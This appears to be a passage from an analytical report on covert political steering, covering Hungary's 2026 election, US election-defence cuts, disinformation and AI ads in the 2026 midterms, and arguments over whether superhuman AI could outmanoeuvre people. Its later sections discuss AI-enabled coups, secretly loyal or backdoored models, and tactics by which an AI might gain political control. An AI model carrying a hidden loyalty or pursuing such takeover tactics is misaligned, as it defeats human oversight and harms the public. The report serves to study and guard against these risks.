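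In an earlier model, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman find that an incompetent ruler can stay in power if economic shocks are not too large, and that the ruler's reputation may even improve while living standards fall. Censorship and buying off the elite are substitutes, so a ruler who does more of one needs less of the other. An assessor who finds little censorship should therefore check whether the ruler is paying the people who might object.

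### Hungary's election of April 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won four elections in a row from 2010, each with a two-thirds majority in parliament. Media Finance Monitor's *Diminishing Returns on Media Capture* describes how the party came to dominate the media. The state and many private companies gave their advertising to loyal outlets. Independent outlets lost income, which made them easier to intimidate and cheaper for the government's friends to buy. Many of the outlets ended up in one foundation, KESMA. *Authoritarianism Was Defeated in Hungary*, from the newsletter exiledpolicy, reports that KESMA controlled nearly 500 outlets and that a 2018 government decree shielded it from a competition inquiry. In terms of Besley and Prat's model, Fidesz had lowered the value of a scoop and put most of the outlets under one owner.

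As audiences moved online, Fidesz paid to promote friendly influencers. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies spent 87 per cent of the €10.6 million that went to political advertising on Google and Meta in Hungary.

Fidesz still lost the election of 12 April 2026. According to Political Capital's *Why State-Sponsored Disinformation Can Fail*, TISZA won 55.8 per cent of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 36.3 per cent and 52 seats. TISZA had become a serious party only two years earlier. Fidesz had designed the electoral system to keep itself in power, as Végh (2026) points out in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*. But the rules favoured the largest party, so they helped TISZA, which took 71 per cent of the seats.

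TISZA's leader, Péter Magyar, had been a member of Fidesz for twenty years. The Journal of Democracy reports that Orbán-controlled media gave him no airtime, so he relied on meeting people and on social media. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary by democracy campaigners, reports that he visited more than 700 towns and villages and that over 2,500 local groups supported the campaign. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) adds that he won over Orbán voters tired of corruption and poor results.

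The economy helped him. The Centre for European Reform's *After the election* (2026) notes that growth had been close to zero for several years, and warns against drawing sweeping lessons from a defeat with mainly domestic causes. Hungary's slow decline fits Guriev and Treisman's model only loosely, because the model concerns economic shocks.

Fidesz also lost the ability to buy political advertisements from Meta, which stopped carrying them in the EU in October 2025, and from Google, which stopped at about the same time. Media Finance Monitor thinks this greatly reduced Fidesz's ability to shape public debate. But the loss of advertising can't have started the party's decline. By June 2025, 53 per cent of Hungarians in one survey already thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister, compared with 44 per cent for Orbán.

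Fidesz's supporters also used AI to make realistic videos of war and other threats. About 73 per cent of social media users saw manipulative AI content during the campaign, and 90 per cent thought its use in politics unacceptable. Political Capital concludes that the videos mostly reinforced what people already believed. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026, even though Fidesz centred its campaign on fear of war.

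Fidesz also misread its own position, because pollsters close to the government kept reporting that the party was winning. A steerer who captures pollsters may end up with polls designed to please. Independent polls showed the danger, but they were useful to Fidesz only if it was willing to believe them.

Media Finance Monitor concludes more generally that a government can't easily buy thousands of online voices who each have their own audience and income. This resembles Besley and Prat's rule with a very large n. Media Finance Monitor acknowledges that the argument is weaker where the state is willing to block platforms or shut down the internet. Michigan Public's *Orbán's defeat is a win for democracy and a warning to Trump* (2026) reports an expert's view that capture can be reversed as long as people can still vote freely.

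Capture can succeed even if it eventually ends, as it did when Orbán was defeated after sixteen years in power. That is enough time to achieve almost any political aim, and many steerers would need only a year or two.

The captured institutions also passed to the next government. Lercher (2026) reports in *«Schluss mit Propaganda»* that Magyar's government ordered the state broadcasters in July 2026 to suspend all news programmes for the time being. TISZA has also moved fast to reshape the presidency, the Constitutional Court and the judiciary. *Breaking the Spell* notes that this has caused some controversy, and raises the question of how much latitude defenders of democracy should give the party. Replacing Orbán's appointees may restore the institutions' independence or may only transfer control of them to TISZA. The test is whether TISZA can dismiss the new appointees when they displease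 it.

### Cuts to American defenders

A government can also weaken defenders openly and legally, as the United States has done since 2025. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert foreign campaigns. She also limited criminal charges under the law on foreign agents to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. CISA, the federal agency that helps protect election systems, put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave and stopped funding a network that election officials used to share warnings. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign propaganda. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

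Officials said these teams had helped suppress lawful speech by Americans or duplicated other work. Gabbard's office said existing intelligence offices would absorb the centre's core functions. Much of the remaining work falls to state election officials, platforms, AI developers and outside researchers. They can find fake accounts, but they can't intercept a foreign agency's messages or force a bank to hand over its records.

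Under the old arrangement, agencies could respond quickly. When a video in October 2024 appeared to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced within about a day that Russians had made it. An assessor should find out who would make such an announcement now, what evidence they could see and how long they would take. The cuts make detection less likely whatever their motive, but they are not evidence that a foreign steerer captured anyone.

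### Replacing people who might refuse

Montesinos had to work through more than a thousand people, any of whom could talk. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence. Even dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and other workers to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse or leak. AI systems that could do these jobs might be loyal only to the person in charge. Forethought is particularly worried about replacing staff in bodies meant to check the government, such as electoral commissions. The paper is mainly about seizing a whole state, but its argument about staff also applies to quieter forms of steering.

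Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

A smaller group also has fewer people who could leak. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 75 per cent with 1,400 people and 1.4 per cent with 14. Both calculations leave out how people influence each other. One public refusal may encourage others to refuse, and fear may keep everyone obedient.

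Copies of a single AI system would behave much more alike than people do, because they share the same training. If the system has a 90 per cent chance of obeying the order, the chance that all 20 copies obey is also about 90 per cent. But a system trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse in all 20 jobs, and the leader could not find a more obliging copy.

Open loyalty to a leader might alarm parliament or the press, so Forethought also considers *secret loyalty*, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. The executive could first replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then tell those systems to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until customers such as government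 departments were using systems that secretly served the executive.

Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears. Forethought calls the deception in existing models basic and easy to discover, and thinks it would currently be very hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system without colleagues noticing. The danger it describes depends on AI that outperforms top human experts, and secret loyalties matter most once important institutions rely on such systems.

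### Safeguards and objections

Forethought proposes rules, technical checks and a wider distribution of power. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, with access to the models' internal workings, training data and, ideally, training code. Security measures would apply to senior executives as well as outsiders, and companies would log and review how staff use their most capable systems.

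Governments would forbid using official AI systems for partisan purposes, buy military systems from several developers and make sure that no one person commands enough of them to stage a coup. Having several developers helps for the same reason as having several newspapers, as long as the developers don't all build on the same underlying model.

These safeguards can fail as Peru's courts did. Forethought accepts that a leader with enough power could remove many of them, but replies that a leader cannot change some of them alone, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government. It also thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts.

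Writing the rules is also difficult. Telling an AI system to follow the law gives it little guidance when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. A system that refuses too readily will be less useful, which will give officials a respectable reason to switch the refusals off. Sharing powerful AI more widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but also gives more people access to dangerous abilities such as hacking. Forethought admits significant uncertainty about which rules would work best.

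Replacing the staff of an electoral commission takes time and is hard to hide, and people who lose their jobs can talk about what they saw. Opponents would therefore have some warning, although in Forethought's scenario a popular president goes ahead despite resignations and an outcry in the press.

The record an AI workforce may leave is another weak point. Fourteen people with access to every instruction could do more damage with one leak than 1,400 people who each knew about one bribe. A leader could delete the logs, but that would make it harder to check whether the systems were still following orders. A leader who replaced every civil servant would still have to persuade voters or stop holding elections, which would make the steering obvious.

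## A full assessment: the United States midterm elections of 2026

On 3 November 2026, halfway through Donald Trump's term, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors. Russian operatives tried to influence these elections with fabricated videos, campaigns ran AI-generated advertisements, and groups tied to the AI industry spent heavily for and against candidates. All three left enough evidence for an assessor to apply the six steps to them.

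Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Most of the AI advertising and the best-known Russian videos had attacked Democrats, but the result is only weak evidence that neither worked. Suppose polls put a Democrat 4 points ahead before a hostile campaign begins, such polls typically miss the lead by about 5 points either way, and the candidate then wins by exactly 4. Someone who had thought there was an even chance that the campaign would reduce the lead by 2 points should now put that chance at 48 per cent. Ten races with the same result would lower it to 31 per cent, but only if polling errors were independent across states, which they seldom are.

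### A fabricated video in Texas

In late 2023, researchers at Clemson University found a Russian operation that Microsoft named Storm-1516 the following April. Its operators stage videos accusing politicians of crimes, often using AI to swap the actors' faces, and spread the videos through fake news sites and influencers. Bloomberg counted more than 190 fabricated stories from the operation between August 2023 and March 2026, according to iPress.ua's *Storm-1516 перетворила російську дезінформацію на конвеєр*.

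In October 2026 the operators began targeting James Talarico, a former teacher and the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In one video, a man posing as a former pupil falsely accused him of sexual assault. The dates below come mainly from KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026).

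| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | Someone opens the X account that will post the videos |
| 20 October | The account posts two videos, and 15 accounts that a Clemson researcher considers bots share the post at once |
| About 12 hours later | Three accounts with large followings share one of the videos |
| Within 24 hours | The video has about 857,000 views, by the count of Alethea, a threat intelligence company |
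| Late on 21 October | X has suspended the first account and one of the large ones, and the other two have removed their posts |
| By 24 October | Clemson's researchers and several other groups have attributed the videos to Storm-1516 |
| 27 October | Copies are still circulating, some with hundreds of shares |
| 3 November | Talarico beats his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton |

To describe this contest, an assessor has to decide what the operators wanted. Two Democratic lawmakers who had read a classified report said Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, thinks operators release such material just before a vote mainly to stir anger or fear and so affect turnout. Whichever aim they had, the operators could watch view counts rise within minutes but had no way to measure votes as quickly.

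Both sides had two years of practice. In October 2024, Storm-1516 spread similar false claims about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's team, recognised the method in 2026, and the accounts that spread the new videos had also spread earlier ones. The operators evidently had not tried to disguise their methods. They may have had little reason to, because the video reached a large audience before anyone attributed it.

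The response was quick by the standards of earlier cases. The real former pupil told a fact-checking site that Talarico had never abused him, according to a Mother Jones article quoted in Off the Kuff's *The Russians are coming for Talarico, too*. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, said Talarico's opponents were slandering him with deepfakes and foreign bots. X acted in a day or two. Even suspending the first account within hours might not have contained the video, because the three large accounts shared it in new posts of their own.

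The number of views puts a rough limit on the video's direct effect. IBTimes UK, citing NBC News, reports that one post drew more than 1.3 million views. Texas has about 9 per cent of the American population, so if all the viewers were American and evenly spread, about 120,000 views came from Texas. If one in a hundred of those views led somebody to switch from Talarico to Paxton, the 1,200 switches would change the gap between them by 2,400 votes, or 0.03 percentage points if turnout matched the roughly 8 million Texans who voted in the 2022 midterms. The true effect could be larger, since other posts carried the video and some people heard the claim without watching it, but even an effect ten times as large would matter only in an extremely close race.

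When they were exposed, the operators lost two accounts and a few posts. By 28 October another fabricated video was circulating, this one about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. It used the name and photograph of a real former intern, who told the Associated Press that the claims were false. Suspensions may not last. X blocked one of Storm-1516's busiest amplifiers, an account with 633,000 followers, after Bloomberg asked about it in March 2026, and restored it a week later.

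The last step is to check whether anyone had removed or weakened the opponents. In 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly traced the claims about Walz to Russia, as The Dispatch's *Claims That Tim Walz Abused Former Students Are Entirely Unsubstantiated* (2024) reported. In 2026, intelligence officials described the Texas operation to The New York Times only anonymously, and CISA, the agency that used to identify such videos in public, did not answer the Associated Press. University and commercial researchers publicly identified the operation instead, within four days. But the named politicians who spoke about Russian meddling that week were both Democrats, so Republican voters had an obvious reason to discount them.

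The video therefore probably did not come close to deciding the Texas race. We cannot tell from Talarico's victory whether it lost him a few votes, won him some sympathy or did neither. To find out, researchers would have needed to interview the same Texans before 20 October and again a week later, and ask which of them had come across the accusation. Even those interviews would not have measured damage to trust in elections, which may have been the operators' aim.

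### Other foreign operations

Several other operations struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Alethea reported that in early October a Russian operation called Doppelgänger was targeting American, Israeli and French elections at once, with more than 50 fake accounts, 150,000 posts and 1,000 bots. Another Russian network, Matryoshka, circulated deepfakes in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher told Americans not to vote Democratic. Bloomberg reported that somebody had inflated those clips' view counts, which is a reason to treat the Talarico figures with some caution too.

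Companies that sell monitoring have a commercial interest in finding inauthentic activity, so an assessor should ask how they arrived at their figures. Cyabra examined 274,000 posts about six races in five states and judged about one in nine to be inauthentic, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Cyabra classed about 19,300 of the 168,000 accounts behind the posts as fake or coordinated. A detector that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of real users, like the one Tian and Rizoiu trained on adaptive operators, would flag 16,800 of the 168,000 accounts even if all of them were genuine. Cyabra's tools may be far more accurate, but its count is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

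Cyabra's own figures also suggest that hardly anyone saw the suspect posts. It found that posts by real users received 99.8 per cent of the views on X. If fake accounts wrote one in nine posts there, their average post drew about a sixtieth as many views as a real user's. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts and had no evidence that they changed anyone's vote.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might have been stopped quietly and others missed. A fuller list may take years to emerge, as it did for the Internet Research Agency's accounts after 2016.

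### Nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements

The AI-generated advertisements were a more open effort because most of their sponsors were known campaigns, party committees and outside groups. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published running totals. The first two rows below come from WSHU's *A Connecticut report shows uptick in AI campaign ads nationally* (2026), the third from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and the last from CNA.

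| Counted up to | Advertisements | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | At least $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Nearly 300 | More than $187 million |

The project had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole of the 2024 elections. Its researchers say the 2026 totals are almost certainly too low, since sponsors labelled only about 27 per cent of the advertisements counted by October. UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026) notes that the totals also include minor uses of AI, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage. The totals are therefore a much better measure of how widely campaigns adopted the tools than of how much they spent on deepfakes.

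More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans. In Michigan, the Senate candidate Mike Rogers released a video of his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting with other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse. In Texas, Paxton's campaign showed an invented Talarico scribbling in a Bible while he talked about God and gender. El-Sayed and Talarico both won. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who did not think the advertisements had made much difference.

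Rivals replied in several ways. Talarico ended his ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff demanded the removal of an unlabelled video that showed him in a beauty salon. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for the House in Wisconsin, wrote to her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, telling him to stop publishing AI videos of her. Wisconsin's law restricting deepfakes in political messages has a gap for federal candidates. Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* reports that Van Orden then adapted his attacks, using her image less often and replacing her with a cartoon duck that had a very similar voice.

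In a survey of voters by a foundation for political consultants, 73 per cent called AI-made images or video in political advertising unacceptable, and 95 per cent said the same of a video showing an opponent saying things they never said, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). Another survey, from the University of California, San Diego, found that 61 per cent were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Neither survey measured whether anybody voted differently. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, warned that a fake may influence voters even when they recognise it.

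Voters asked which AI advertisements they remember also cannot count the ones that fooled them. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, told NPR that he knew he had watched some because he remembered thinking they were clearly fake, though he had forgotten the details. The researchers' list has a similar gap, because unlabelled advertisements with convincing footage are the hardest to identify. Clumsy advertisements are therefore likely to be overrepresented in both the researchers' count and voters' memories, much as careless covert operations are among those that investigators catch.

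The losses are hard to interpret too. An advertisement that raised a candidate from 44 per cent to 46 would have worked, even though the candidate lost. Republicans sponsored most of these advertisements in a year when voters were turning against Republicans, and candidates who are behind have more reason to try something risky. Some races were never close. Bruce Blakeman, whose campaign showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promoting a "political delusion pill", lost to her by about 20 points.

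The wins are no better evidence than the losses of whether the method works. Earlier in the year, an advertisement supporting Paxton showed Senator John Cornyn, his rival for the Republican nomination, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton beat Cornyn and then lost to Talarico, so the same method would be judged a success after the first race and a failure after the second.

A campaign could test an AI advertisement by running it in some randomly chosen television markets and comparing polls there with polls elsewhere. The test might well find no effect, since campaign contact seldom changes votes in general elections. It would also miss benefits other than persuasion. New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggested that these advertisements are probably better at raising money and getting supporters to vote than at changing minds. They can also save money. Fred Davis,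 who makes campaign advertisements, said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film could now cost $200,000 to generate. Campaigns could therefore adopt AI advertisements even if they persuade no better than conventional ones.

### The AI industry against Alex Bores

In the third case, people with an interest in AI used ordinary political tools. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. It supports national rules for AI instead of separate state laws. It started in August 2025 and has raised more than $140 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By 26 October 2026 it had spent about $35 million on elections, and nearly a quarter of that went toward opposing one man.

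Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in central Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

The attacks began in December (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). A second advertisement in January said Bores had made money from technology for deportations while working at the data company Palantir. Bores said he had never worked on the deportation contract, and within days his campaign sent a letter accusing the super PAC of defamation, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The super PAC refused to back down.

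Funded support took longer to arrive. On 19 February, about ten weeks after the first attack, a group backed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced it was spending $450,000 to support Bores, by which time the other side had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). His campaign told The Verge (2026) that he bought no advertising until 11 May. Until then he relied on interviews and news coverage, and presented the attacks as proof that powerful people feared him. In November he had thanked the super PAC for drawing attention to AI regulation.

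The main sums below come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Aim | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat Bores | Leading the Future | More than $8 million |
| Elect Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Anthropic indirectly funds | More than $13 million |
| Elect Bores | You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million |
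| Elect Bores | DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | $2.5 million |
| Elect Micah Lasher | Former mayor Michael Bloomberg | At least $10 million |

Super PACs report their spending to a federal regulator, so these sums were public. But both camps were also linked to accounts that hid their backing. Politico connected You Can Push Back, which declined to comment, to at least eight accounts that praised Bores, according to The Verge (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked an offshoot of Leading the Future to fake accounts, including one that posed as an extreme critic of AI. The offshoot said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

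On 23 June, Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39 per cent to about 35. In November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi had given Bores a 10 per cent chance of winning and Lasher 61 per cent. The day before the vote, they gave Bores 31 per cent and Lasher 68. Both men had gained at the expense of the other candidates, so the market provides no evidence that the attacks reduced Bores's chances. Independent polls had him nine points behind in April, and some had him ahead in May.

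Many observers think the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin is an ally of Bores, but a strategist who supported Lasher said much the same in *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), joking that he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was working with Bores.

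Other explanations also fit. More than $19 million of spending in his favor, much of it late, may have raised support for Bores. He may have risen anyway as the novelty of two famous first-time candidates wore off. The attacks could also have helped him by making him known to people who had never heard of him, then hurt him by putting off enough of them to cost him the race, which he lost by four points. Leading the Future's allies argue that his support came from Anthropic's money, while his rivals cited that money when they called him a pawn in a fight between two companies. Lasher had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, as well as Bloomberg's money.

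The attacks on Bores helped bring about the spending that countered them. Larsen said he joined in the spending because of what he called threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Anyone judging whether attacking Bores was a good decision should count that spending as one of its consequences, even though it makes the effect of the advertisements themselves impossible to isolate.

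The winner's views matter more to the assessment than the margin. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take cues from either. Brad Carson, who runs the Public First network that includes Jobs and Democracy PAC, had said before the vote that his side would "win either way" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). If the aim was to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat, the attack failed even though its target lost.

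But the seat may not have been the main aim. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, said that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future appeared to be copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown in his unsuccessful 2024 Senate campaign. If the spending was meant as a signal, the steering worked, if at all, through capture by threat, and its targets were legislators who had not yet written a bill.

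The threat may not have been very effective. Legislators could see that in the New York race, the one candidate Leading the Future set out to defeat received more than twice as much help as opposition. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat on the same day after criticising AI money and defying White House pressure to drop a bill on AI transparency. Politicians could also have kept quiet about AI because it was a minor concern for most voters, rather than because they feared a super PAC. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people.

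A legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no public record of the decision. An assessor could compare how many AI bills state legislators introduced before and after the attacks on Bores, and interview legislators who dropped a bill. The comparison would have to account for other changes in 2026, including the federal government's own campaign against state AI laws.

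## Judging the claim for AI far more capable than today's

People did all the steering in the midterm cases, though some used AI tools. The larger worry is a system that plans, persuades and coordinates far better than any person. Nobody has such a system to test, so an assessor has to rely on argument, history and games in which AI has played against opponents who adapt.

### The case that opponents would not matter

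Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a chess example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves, because that would take at least equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as an AI steering the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

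The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because nobody can describe the winning plan. A beginner can't describe how the chess program Stockfish will beat them, and loses anyway. But people trust that prediction because Stockfish has already won many games, and no AI has a similar record in politics. The analogy shows what to expect if an AI is the stronger player, but it isn't evidence that the AI is stronger. Even a stronger player can lose if it starts at a disadvantage. A chess program that starts without its queen can lose to a strong human, and an AI would enter politics without an office, voters or police.

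The side that looked weaker has sometimes won. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. At the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of his side. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them as well.

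Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war. He took the emperor hostage and for some months gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannon. Kokotajlo thinks that modestly better technology explains only part of their success. He suggests that the rest came from skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests and the local rulers had no chance to learn. An AI might therefore need only a similar edge over its opponents. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

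Kokotajlo says he is no historian and did not study the cases in detail. According to Macmillan's textbook page *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox helped Cortés take the Aztec capital as much as Spanish arms and strategy did. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* adds that historians have also stressed firepower, horses and divisions within the empires. When readers brought up disease, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too and that no plague had helped Afonso.

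All three men also used open violence, which a covert political steerer can't use. But it can exploit existing rivalries as they did, and get its way without supporters by showing one faction how to beat another. This works best on people who haven't seen it before. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, eventually turned on them and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, but by then he could not retake his capital.

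An AI would have further advantages that no conquistador had. It could find a new tactic in hours. In the earlier model of tactics that wear out, a steerer who needs half a day to find a new tactic, against opponents who need a week to counter it, has a working one 93 per cent of the time. The AI could run a copy of itself in each of the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, and the copies could share every lesson immediately without competing for promotion. It could also wait years for a scandal or a vacancy, because it would have no election to win.

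### The case that extra intelligence would not be enough

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many fields. They argue that its advantage will be largest in work that somebody can judge on its own merits soon after it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. A strategy for a company or a country takes years to show results and depends on many people who are hard to predict. Beyond some horizon, even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, much as chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

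Barak and Edelman also object to picturing the contest as AI against unaided humans. The people resisting an AI with long-term goals would have AI of their own for short tasks such as securing computers or detecting misinformation. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have an insurmountable lead, because the human executive would already benefit from most of what AI does well.

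Checking a proposal usually takes less skill than inventing it, so the human executive would not have to match the AI's creativity either. An adviser who recommends selling at a loss to gain market share can explain how the plan should work, and the executive can then check whether market share rises. A plan that nobody can check along the way requires blind trust, which few boards or cabinets would give.

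They also argue that an AI can't learn by trial and error unless it sometimes succeeds. If every step of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a hundred-step plan 0.6 per cent of the time. Nobody can rerun an election to try a different approach, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move.

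This argument has weakened more than the others since Barak and Edelman wrote. At the time, training by trial and error had achieved little outside games, but developers have since used it to improve AI at long programming tasks. However, a computer can test a program in seconds, and no such test exists for a ten-year political strategy.

AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where chaos limits how large that advantage can be. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

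Political opponents also have moves that chess players lack. They can change the rules during the contest, or combine against whoever is ahead even if they dislike each other. They can cut off access by closing accounts or shutting down the computers an AI runs on. And a defender who inspects at random keeps some protection even against a perfect predictor, as in the inspection game. None of this helps if the opponents don't know they are in a contest, or if the AI has gained control of the people who would have to act.

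### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than chess is. Seven players each run a European power before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Whoever holds a majority of them wins. Before each turn the players negotiate in private. They then give their orders simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Nobody can grow much without allies, but every alliance must eventually break because only one player can win.

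*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program built at Meta. Cicero used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do, chose its own orders in response, and wrote messages to fit its plan. In 40 anonymous online games it averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. No message sent during the games indicated that a player thought Cicero was an AI.

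The same research group had earlier trained a program by having it play against itself. The program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, because it had learned habits that potential allies did not share. This counts against simply extrapolating from chess, because a program can become unbeatable at a two-player zero-sum game without knowing anything about people, but self-play alone doesn't guarantee success once it needs allies. Cicero needed records of more than 125,000 human games, and there are nowhere near that many comparable elections.

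Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero again, against players who knew from the start that they would face an AI. Cicero won 20 of 24 games. Copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled.

The humans adapted to Cicero. About 5 per cent of their messages to it were deliberate lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other. They also seemed to get better at identifying it. Their accuracy, measured by F-score, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But each game had so many copies of Cicero that a player who labelled every opponent as Cicero would probably have scored about 0.8.

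Cicero's strength was in choosing orders rather than persuading people. Its suggestions changed a human's planned move 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent for suggestions from other humans. In games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

The retest gives assessors a reason not to rely on detection alone, because players who knew about the AI still lost to it. But they could not expel it under the rules, had ten minutes a turn, and were usually outnumbered. Cicero's main skill also has few equivalents in politics, where nobody can list every legal move or calculate exactly what happens when two moves conflict.

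### Language models in Diplomacy and similar games

Cicero combined a small language model with a purpose-built planner, but newer general-purpose models can play Diplomacy without special training or a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models, each playing France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better. As a player's territory grew, its relations with the others usually worsened, as one would expect if players turn against a leader.

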